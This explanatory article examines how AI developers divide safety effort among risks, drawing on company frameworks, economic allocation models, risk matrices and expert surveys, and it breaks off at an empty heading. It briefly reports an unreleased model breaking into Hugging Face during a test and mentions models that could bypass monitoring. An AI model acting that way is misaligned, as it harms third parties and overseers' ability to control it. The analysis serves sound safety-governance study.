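# How AI developers divide safety effort among risks

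## What is being allocated, and who decides?

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, postponed a research project on extreme security by four and a half months and moved the project's resources to a long list of more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic explained in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of dated safety goals, that it expected the ordinary improvements to yield more safety.

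Every developer of highly capable AI models has to divide limited resources among several risks. The models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They might also manipulate people on a large scale or escape their operators' control. *Safety effort* means the staff, computing power, money and management attention that a developer devotes to reducing harm from AI systems, and the delay it accepts for that purpose. Its *risk portfolio* is the set of risks among which it divides that effort.

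### Three levels of division

Developers divide effort among categories of risk, among safeguards within a category, and between safety work and everything else the company does.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, lists four categories of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list, but with automated AI research and misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) in place of loss of control. The listed risks do not all receive equal effort. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for three of its four categories, and describes its approach to manipulation as still exploratory.

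Within a category, the developer has to choose among safeguards and lines of research. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's response relies on monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment work to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a system can reach. Anthropic's May 2026 decision was also a choice among safeguards, since both projects protect its models and systems from theft and sabotage.

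A single safeguard can address more than one category of risk, though. Google notes that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) generally helps against both misuse and the risks of automated AI research. OpenAI warns in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that a model with strong cyber abilities that could also bypass monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all its other risks. Time spent on security can therefore count towards several categories, and a breakdown of effort by category would misclassify it.

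Developers divide safety effort among categories of risk and among safeguards. The split between safety and the rest of the business limits how much effort there is to divide. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Google wants each safeguard to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". If a product launch takes engineers away from safety work, the head of safety has fewer to divide between cyberattack and biological misuse, however good the reasoning about those two risks is.

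### What counts as effort

Safety effort includes computing power as well as staff and money, because many safeguards run on the same chips that train and serve the models. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, which samples a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. Chips running the monitor can't be used at the same time to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, and a count of staff alone would miss this tradeoff.

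Delay is harder to find in a budget. In the same month, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as The Next Web also reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the background, which was the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI was writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

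A company that delays a release postpones revenue and loses ground to any rivals that don't wait, but its staff get more time to finish the safeguards. Delay is an unusual kind of safety effort because it can help with several risks at once. If a company delays a release by two weeks to rebuild a test environment, the people who work on biological misuse also get two more weeks, provided they haven't been moved to the rebuilding.

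Management attention is also limited. Anthropic writes that many of the goals in its roadmap require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines. It publishes the goals as a "forcing function", a public commitment that makes the work hard to put off. Such commitments take up senior people's time rather than chips, and they presumably become less effective if a company has too many at once.

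These forms of effort have no common unit. A developer with too few security engineers cannot make up for them with spare chips, and a virologist may be of little use on network security. So a decision to move "resources" from one risk to another may shift less effort than it appears to.

### Five decisions and four terms

A developer that reconsiders its work on a risk has five courses open to it, apart from leaving things as they are.

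- It can reinforce the work, which means adding effort to a risk that already receives some. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of datacentres and for platform security to an existing security programme.
- It can redeploy people or chips from one risk or safeguard to another.
- It can defer the work, with or without a stated condition for taking it up again. Anthropic's decision of May 2026 was a redeployment and a deferral together, and it came with a new date.
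- It can hand the risk over to another body: a different team, an industry group, a government agency. OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and left it to its usage policies and its investigations of misuse.
- It can abandon the work. Anthropic no longer routinely runs one check on its training data, which had turned up nothing that its other reviews missed.

Announcements often don't make clear whether work is being redeployed, deferred or abandoned. In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" because it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the company's own safeguards to find weak points. This redeploys attention, but the wording could mean that the drills are deferred with no set date or that they have ended. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the work, because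 a deferred project can resume when conditions change, while someone has to argue again for an abandoned one.

Four terms describe what people gain and give up in such decisions. They are easiest to understand through the example of a household with one free Saturday and a little money to spend on home safety.

The *marginal return* on a risk is how much one more unit of effort would reduce the expected harm from it (the harm weighted by its probability). The first smoke alarm in a house has a high marginal return and the sixth has almost none, even though fire itself is just as dangerous.

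The *opportunity cost* of effort is the harm it would have prevented in its best alternative use. If the family spends its Saturday fitting the sixth alarm, the opportunity cost is the fall that repairing the stair rail would have prevented.

A *sunk cost* is time or money already spent that cannot be recovered. Suppose the family has paid for a burglar alarm that has never worked. The money is gone whether they keep trying to fix the alarm or throw it out, so having spent it is no reason to keep trying.

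*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, such as the chance of a serious fire in a house with working alarms.

Ranking risks by residual risk can give a different order from ranking them by marginal return. A developer may face a large residual risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce, and a smaller one that a month of engineering would halve. The larger risk is the better reason to hold back a model, but working on the smaller one may still be the better use of the month. Marginal return is also different from "marginal risk", a phrase developers' policies use for the risk that a company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

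### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and recommends what to do. It can also recommend longer-term investments that it expects later models to need. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf and is responsible for resourcing the work. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and call for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

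The advisers have little power. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board committee is a stronger check. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. But the committee oversees decisions that management has already framed, so it is poorly placed to notice a risk that has received too little work.

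Parts of this structure are changing. OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026 and said in August that it was rewriting the framework, as The Next Web reported. In a November statement, OpenAI still named both the advisory group and the board committee, but said only that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The looser wording could mean that the review requirement has weakened, or it could reflect the statement's wider scope, which covers research and internal use as well as release.

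At Anthropic, the central role belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer's listed duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", which makes Anthropic unusually explicit about who should ensure that the work is properly resourced. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. The officer and the chief executive approve the report, decide whether its assessment is adequate and settle any resulting plans for development or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that elects part of the board. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is roughly the argument that other companies' models are already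 dangerous.

Google is much less specific about who decides. Before it externally releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable, but Google does not name that function or state whom it answers to. Its short section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems.

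The written procedures at all three companies centre on whether the risk from a particular model is acceptable, which is a different question from where to assign more engineers. A body can find every category of risk acceptable without comparing what more work on each would achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic assign responsibility for resources, but neither policy sets out a procedure for comparing risks when allocating those resources. The decision of May 2026 looks like ordinary management, since Anthropic wrote "we decided" and named no person or committee.

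### Early statements of the portfolio idea

The idea that safety work should form a portfolio predates all of these policies, whose first versions date from September 2023 (Anthropic), December 2023 (OpenAI) and May 2024 (Google). In 2017 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, argued in a blog post called *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* that research teams should start from different assumptions about how advanced AI systems would work, because nobody could yet know. Some of the research would turn out to be useless, she argued, but spreading it across different assumptions would make it more likely that at least some of the teams were right. Krakovna was writing about a whole field, in which no single manager moves people between teams.

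Anthropic applied the idea to a single company in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The company was uncertain how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are deliberate misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control systems more capable than people, so the right course is not to build them.

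Anthropic proposed to work on better techniques for making AI systems safe and better tests of how safe they are, because the combination would be useful whichever of the three scenarios proves true. If the optimists are right, good tests will confirm it. In the intermediate scenario, the techniques may prevent a catastrophe, and the tests will show whether they have worked. If the pessimists are right, the techniques will fail, but the tests will provide the evidence needed to persuade other developers and governments to stop.

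This portfolio divides effort by how hard it might be to make AI safe, while the later policies divide it by kind of harm. A company could cover all three scenarios well and still neglect cyberattacks, or cover every kind of harm with methods that work only in the optimistic scenario. Neither Krakovna nor Anthropic said how large each part should be.

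## How should effort be divided in principle?

Krakovna and Anthropic left open how a developer should divide its effort among risks. The standard answer in economics is that the last unit of effort on each risk should prevent the same amount of harm.

### The equal-marginal-return rule

Suppose a company has a fixed number of safety teams to divide among risks. If adding a team to risk A would prevent more harm than removing one from risk B would allow, the company can prevent more harm overall by moving a team from B to A. It can repeat such moves until none helps.

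The stopping point is the best possible division if returns diminish, so that each additional team on a risk prevents less harm than the one before, and if work on one risk doesn't affect the others. Every team then prevents at least as much harm as it could on any other risk, so even moving many teams at once wouldn't reduce harm further.

When effort comes in small units, such as hours or dollars, calculus gives the same condition. Let R(x) be the harm that x hours of work on a risk would prevent, and R′(x) the marginal return. In the best division of a fixed total, R′(x) has the same value, λ, for every risk that gets any effort. A risk gets none if even its first hour would return less than λ. The number λ is the value of one more hour, and therefore the opportunity cost of an hour.

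In an invented example, risks A, B and C have expected losses of 100, 60 and 20, in arbitrary units. A team working on A removes 10% of the remaining expected loss from that risk, a team working on B removes 30%, and a team working on C removes 50%. The table shows how much expected loss each successive team would prevent.

| Team added | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
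| Second | 9.0 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Third | 8.1 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |

A company with six teams should pick the six largest numbers in the table. That puts two teams on A, three on B and one on C, and prevents 68.4 units of harm. Putting everyone on A, the largest risk, prevents only 46.9, so concentrating on the most frightening risk is a serious mistake. An equal split does surprisingly well, preventing 64.6, and a manager with poor estimates might reasonably start from something like it.

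After the best split, the remaining risk is 81 for A, about 21 for B and 10 for C. A is still by far the largest, but that is no reason to move a team to it, because a third team on A would prevent less than the third team on B does.

Suppose an experiment reveals a problem with the third team's work on B, which will now prevent 4.4 units instead of 8.8. The team should move to A, where it would prevent 8.1 units, making the total 67.7 instead of 64.0. Any time and money the company has already spent on B shouldn't affect this decision. But if retraining the team and handing over its work would lose more than 3.7 units of prevention, the team should stay on B.

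A real developer would have to make the comparison separately for each kind of effort, and might find that A should get more chips and fewer engineers. It would also have to estimate the numbers in the table, which is much harder than choosing among them.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

One popular way to estimate a marginal return is to break it into three factors. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, Holden Karnofsky first developed the approach around 2013 to help a charitable funder choose causes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, produced a quantitative version in 2014, with these definitions:

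- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar represents.

When someone multiplies the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal return.

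Suppose the company in the example has assigned two teams to A, two to B and one to C, and has one more to assign.

| | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1.0 | 0.16 | 50 | 8.1 |
| Risk B | 0.6 | 0.29 | 50 | 8.8 |
| Risk C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 100 | 5.0 |

The team should go to B, even though A is the most important of the three and C is the most neglected. People who argue for work on a risk often cite just one of these factors, usually its size or how few people work on it, but neither is enough on its own.

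The product can also mislead because a risk's tractability can change as more people work on it. For B, it rises from 0.21 for the second team to 0.29 for the third, so last year's estimate may be wrong now. Tractability stays constant only if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. The EA Forum entry recommends the framework for problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic returns. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work affects the value of more work, so that the framework also covers constant or increasing returns.

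Neglectedness is also a problematic measure when nobody works on a risk, because adding the first person is an infinite percentage increase. An advocate can exploit this by defining a problem narrowly. If twenty people work on cyberattack but none of them looks at attacks on water utilities, the narrower problem seems infinitely neglected, even if a twenty-first person would achieve just as much on any other part of cyberattack.

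If a manager can estimate directly how much harm the next team would prevent, the three factors add nothing. They help when each factor is easier to estimate than the harm itself, as may be the case for a broad field such as alignment. A manager can usually find out how many people work on alignment and form some view of what doubling their number would do, but would struggle to say how much harm one more engineer would prevent.

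### When moving one team at a time fails

Some protection is only as good as its weakest part. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with an island where each inhabitant maintains one stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. A developer guarding its model weights is in a similar position if thieves can either hack the network or bribe an employee. As long as bribery is easier, better network defences don't make the weights any safer.

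If both routes are equally easy, adding a team to just one achieves nothing, because the thieves will use the other. A company that considered one move at a time would find none that helps and stop, even though two teams, one on each route, might prevent a great deal. It has to treat the defences as one project and compare what the teams would prevent together with what they could do elsewhere.

Work that is useless below a minimum size creates a similar problem. As a writer on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog observes, a town either filters its water in a certain way or it doesn't, and in such cases, choosing whatever prevents the most harm per dollar can go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has six teams. One project needs four teams and would prevent 40 units of harm. Two others need three teams each and would prevent 27 units each. The four-team project prevents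 the most harm per team, 10 units against 9, but choosing it leaves two teams with nothing useful to do. The two smaller projects use all six teams and together prevent 54 units.

Minimum sizes also matter when a company makes cuts. If a project needs three teams to work, removing one loses all of the benefit while saving only a third of the staff, so the company should either keep the project at full strength or close it. Cutting every project by the same percentage can leave several of them too small to work.

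Conversely, the value of a safeguard that reduces several risks is easy to miss. In the three-risk example, suppose a team securing model weights would prevent 6 units of harm from A and 5 from B. The manager responsible for A would turn it down, because a third team working only on A would prevent 8.1. B's manager would prefer the existing third team, which prevents 8.8. But the security team would prevent 11 units in all, more than each of four of the six teams in the best division. A company that lets the manager of each risk category bid separately for staff will tend to neglect shared safeguards, unless someone adds up the benefits across categories.

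### Catastrophes that interact

The equal-return rule also holds only if the value of preventing one disaster doesn't depend on what else the company or society prevents. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this condition fails for very large disasters. They asked which of several catastrophes, such as a pandemic or nuclear terrorism, a society should avert. They defined the benefit of averting one as the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate the danger, and the cost as the share it would have to give up. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends averting every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost.

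In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. It would be willing to give up as much as 40% to prevent one disaster while still facing the other, so each project passes the usual cost-benefit test. But preventing one leaves society poorer, which makes a further sacrifice hurt more, so it would give up at most 60% to prevent both, not 80%. On their welfare scale, preventing neither disaster scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73 and preventing just one scores −4.62. Society therefore does best by preventing only one, even though the two disasters are identical.

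The general result is that "benefits add, costs multiply". Martin and Pindyck convert each benefit into a utility measure B and each cost into a matching measure K. Society should then choose the set of catastrophes for which 1 plus the sum of the Bs, divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, is largest. If it is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, averting catastrophe 2 as well is worthwhile only if

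B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁.

Averting catastrophe 2 on its own would only require a ratio above 1. So the more valuable the first project is, the harder it is to justify another.

Society also cannot simply start with the best project and work down the list. In another of their examples, the first of three catastrophes has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and the other two each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. If society can avert only one, the first is the best choice, with a score of 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the other two scores 1.41, the highest of any combination. To be sure of finding the best set, society may have to compare whole combinations.

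The effect depends on how much each further loss hurts people as they get poorer. It disappears under logarithmic utility, one standard assumption, and the ordinary test then works. It also fades when the projects are small and few. No developer spends a noticeable share of the world's consumption on safety, so the result doesn't apply directly to a company's budget. Something similar may apply to the delays a company accepts. It might absorb one two-week pause easily but find the fourth ruinous, so the harm from each pause would depend on how many others it had already agreed to.

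Martin and Pindyck consider disasters that society survives, though poorer. If a disaster would instead end civilisation, the interaction can be reversed, so that success against one danger strengthens the case for working on another. Suppose a civilisation faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of destroying it. Removing one raises its chance of survival from 25% to 50%. Removing the other as well raises it from 50% to 100%, a gain twice as large. AI developers list some harms that society would recover from and others, such as loss of control, that it might not, so neither correction applies to all the risks they list.

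### How much to spend in total

The equal-return rule divides a given amount of effort, but developers must also choose the amount. The best-known model of that choice comes from computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) considers a firm that protects a single set of information. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. The expected loss is then vL, where L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability of an attack. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each further dollar lowers it by less. Because the firm makes one decision and cares only about its average financial result, it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

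For two broad classes of relationship between spending and the chance of a breach, the best amount never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, as *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on the model, explains. (The number e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.) The bound is easy to derive for one of the classes, in which every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, just as every team did in the three-risk example:

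1. After the firm spends z dollars, the remaining expected loss is vL·e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is.
2. The last dollar saves a·vL·e^(−az). Setting this equal to 1 gives the best spending, z = ln(a·vL)/a.
3. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(k)/k, where k stands for a·vL.
4. That share is largest when k equals e, and its value there is 1/e.

A firm should spend nothing on security if the spending would be very ineffective, and only a little if it would be very effective, because a little then buys nearly all the protection the firm could want. The share of its expected loss that a firm should spend peaks between these extremes. At the peak, a firm with an expected loss of $10 million spends about $3.7 million and still expects to lose another $3.7 million. Gordon and Loeb also concluded that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable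 information, which may be too expensive to protect.

The mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended the 37% bound to a much wider range of relationships between spending and risk. But critics who relaxed one of the original conditions found cases where a firm should spend up to 100% of the expected loss. In a simple case, each dollar removes the same amount of risk, rather than the same fraction, until none is left. If complete protection costs $9.5 million and the expected loss is $10 million, the firm should buy all of it. Safeguards with a minimum size can also break the bound. Since nobody knows how risk falls with spending for most AI risks, 37% is a poor guide to how much a developer should spend on them.

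A more serious limitation is that L, in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016), is the loss to the firm. Losses to customers and bystanders count only so far as the firm ends up paying for them through lawsuits, fines or lost business. In an invented example, a breach carries an expected loss of $10 million for the firm and $40 million for everyone else, and the first $1 million spent on security removes about a quarter of the risk. The firm should spend about $3.7 million if it counts only its own losses, and about $9 million if it counts everyone's. The extra $5.4 million would prevent more than $13 million of harm, but four-fifths of that benefit would go to other people, and the firm's share wouldn't cover the cost.

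An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people with no connection to the developer. So a developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on safety and divide the money badly. In the three-risk example, suppose the company would bear all of the loss from C but only a tenth of the losses from A and B. Even if its managers made no errors of reasoning, applying the equal-return rule to the company's own losses would lead them to put four teams on C, two on B and none on A, the largest risk. The six teams would then prevent about 49 units of harm instead of 68.

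### Early work and late work

Some risks have arrived and others may be years away, but the examples so far treat them all as present at once. This matters because the value of work depends on when people do it.

In 2014, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the main considerations for work on existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). His argument for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

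Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing a mistaken plan does more good the sooner it happens. Training people and building an organisation early leaves more time to use the results, and early recruiting can multiply the labour available later. Some research also has to be done in successive stages, so a larger staff can't make up for a late start. In 2014, Ord advised favouring planning and growth for the next decade and leaving most direct research until after that.

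Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of the direct work early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive. If it comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, and because returns diminish, each hour of work will have counted for more. He compared a scenario in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. If the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, an extra unit of work is worth 1/r, where r is the total that the problem will ever receive. The relative value of work aimed at the early scenario is then the product of three ratios:

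- how likely the early scenario is compared with the late one (median estimate 0.22)
- how well aimed today's work is for the early scenario compared with the late one (1.5)
- how much total work the late scenario will receive compared with the early one (10)

The product is about 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario comes out more than three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done today attracts more work in future. In that model the ratio falls to about 0.66, which favours the late scenario.

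Cotton-Barratt took his inputs from a handful of colleagues, who disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the three ratios gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. He concluded that work on the two scenarios has broadly similar value, and that the models weakly support paying more attention to the early one. The probabilities have also changed since 2015, when he wrote that almost everyone thought the late scenario much more likely. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, and a roughly one in five chance that it arrives within five years.

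The structure of the argument still holds, and it applies equally to a single company with several risks. Two risks may be equally likely and equally hard to reduce, but the earlier one will receive 10 team-years of work before it arrives and the later one 100. If returns are logarithmic, the next team-year is then worth ten times as much on the earlier risk. This gives a developer whose next model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks a reason to put cyber work ahead of work on a danger it expects in five years.

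Waiting is better when useful information will arrive in time to act on it. Suppose, as a last invented example, that research started today has a one in four chance of addressing the right version of a problem, and that a year of testing would raise this to three in four. Waiting triples the value of the research if the risk doesn't arrive before the delayed work is ready, so the company should wait unless it thinks the chance of the risk arriving by then is more than two in three. A slow project has to start well before the risk arrives to be ready in time.

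Ord argues against waiting for certainty about when transformative AI will arrive, because the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until events are under way. He recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, likewise concluded that philanthropic funders should probably spend more now. But Ord suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have gone too far in this direction and neglected work that takes five years or more to bring benefits. He estimates that a five-year project has about a one in five chance of finishing too late, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he agreed that work on early scenarios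 has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

Anthropic's decision in May 2026 involved a choice of this sort. Ordinary security improvements start to help as soon as engineers finish them, which is a reason to do them first if a serious attack could come soon. Anthropic may lose very little by postponing the research on extreme security if extra people could speed it up later. But if that research consists of long stages that must follow one another, hiring more people later won't make up for the four and a half months of delay.

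## How can risks be ranked when their probabilities are unknown?

To divide effort well, a developer needs to estimate how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much the risk would fall with further work. There are few past cases of severe AI harm from which to calculate these estimates, so developers have to rely on judgement. They can organise that judgement using risk matrices, failure mode and effects analysis, structured expert elicitation or quantitative risk models.

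To compare the methods, suppose there is a 9% chance that criminals will use a developer's model to shut down a power grid in the next year, causing $9 billion of damage. There is also a 0.1% chance that someone will use the model to make and release a biological weapon, causing $100 billion of damage (with deaths converted into money). The expected loss is $810 million for the grid attack and $100 million for the biological attack. The developer has to rank the risks without knowing these figures.

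### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Its designers rate every cell in advance, and staff place each risk in a cell. The simplest version has four cells.

| | Loss under $10 billion | Loss of $10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year or more | Medium | High |
| Under 10% a year | Low | Medium |

Even if staff choose the right band every time, the matrix rates the grid attack low and the biological attack medium. This order is wrong, since the expected loss from the grid attack is eight times larger. A manager might still put the biological attack first because society would find it harder to recover from. But the matrix doesn't capture that reasoning, since it would rate the biological attack medium even if its probability were one in a billion.

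The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can systematically rate smaller risks above larger ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain his argument in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015) with a four-cell matrix and a set of risks whose frequency and severity always add up to the same number. The size of each risk is frequency times severity, and because their sum is fixed, this product is largest when the two are equal. The largest risks are therefore moderate on both scales, and they fall in the low cell. Risks that are high on one scale and close to zero on the other are small, but they fall in the medium cells.

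Risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order when the more severe risks are less likely. Suppose probability and severity, each scored from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and a matrix divides both scales at 0.5. Every risk it rates medium is then smaller than every risk it rates low, so a manager who always put medium risks ahead of low ones would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such risks, which are common because organisations have usually worked hard to make their worst accidents rare. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

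Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. Its low rating, however, covered risks that differed a thousandfold. The matrix failed only when the researchers added artificial cases, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions about priorities, but shouldn't set priorities by the ratings alone.

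The four-cell matrix shows why this is reasonable. Any risk rated high has an expected loss of at least $1 billion, and any risk rated low has an expected loss below that. Staff can therefore safely rank high risks ahead of low ones, provided they have chosen the right bands. They can infer very little from a medium rating. So a matrix can help with a first sort of a long list, but it can't determine whether a rare, severe risk should rank above a common, mild one.

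### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a product or process could fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure. An AI developer might note that its misuse filter could miss a request for help with a pathogen because the user has split it across ten conversations. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

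A team might score the two example risks like this:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| Biological attack | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The result is a tie, and raising or lowering the last score for the biological attack by one would break it. The scores are also only ranks. Here a severity of 10 represents eleven times as much damage as an 8, not 25% more. Multiplying ranks produces a number that looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

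The method is better at finding weak safeguards than at comparing whole categories of risk. Adding monitoring across conversations might lower the detection score for the biological attack from 8 to 4. The team would have found a specific gap to close through the analysis, but the lower score wouldn't prove that the risk had halved.

### Asking experts

Both methods depend on who does the scoring. Structured expert elicitation is meant to make such judgements less haphazard. In a Delphi study, its best-known form, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them the spread of answers and the reasons given, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the rest, and exchanging reasons removes disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

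Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments add no new safeguards:

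| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are almost identical and all five intervals overlap, so the results give little basis for ranking these risks. The intervals also describe only the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. Overreliance on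 AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

There is even more reason to be cautious about the absolute probabilities. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths.

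The study's categories are also too broad for a developer dividing its staff. The grid attack and the biological attack would both fall under "weapons and cyberattacks", so a developer can't use the study to choose between them. The organisers didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, but they did ask for a second set of estimates, which assumed that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, but higher estimates also have more room to fall, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

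Surveys of this kind go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. One of IST's directors notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident and that a lot has happened since.

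### Importance and tractability

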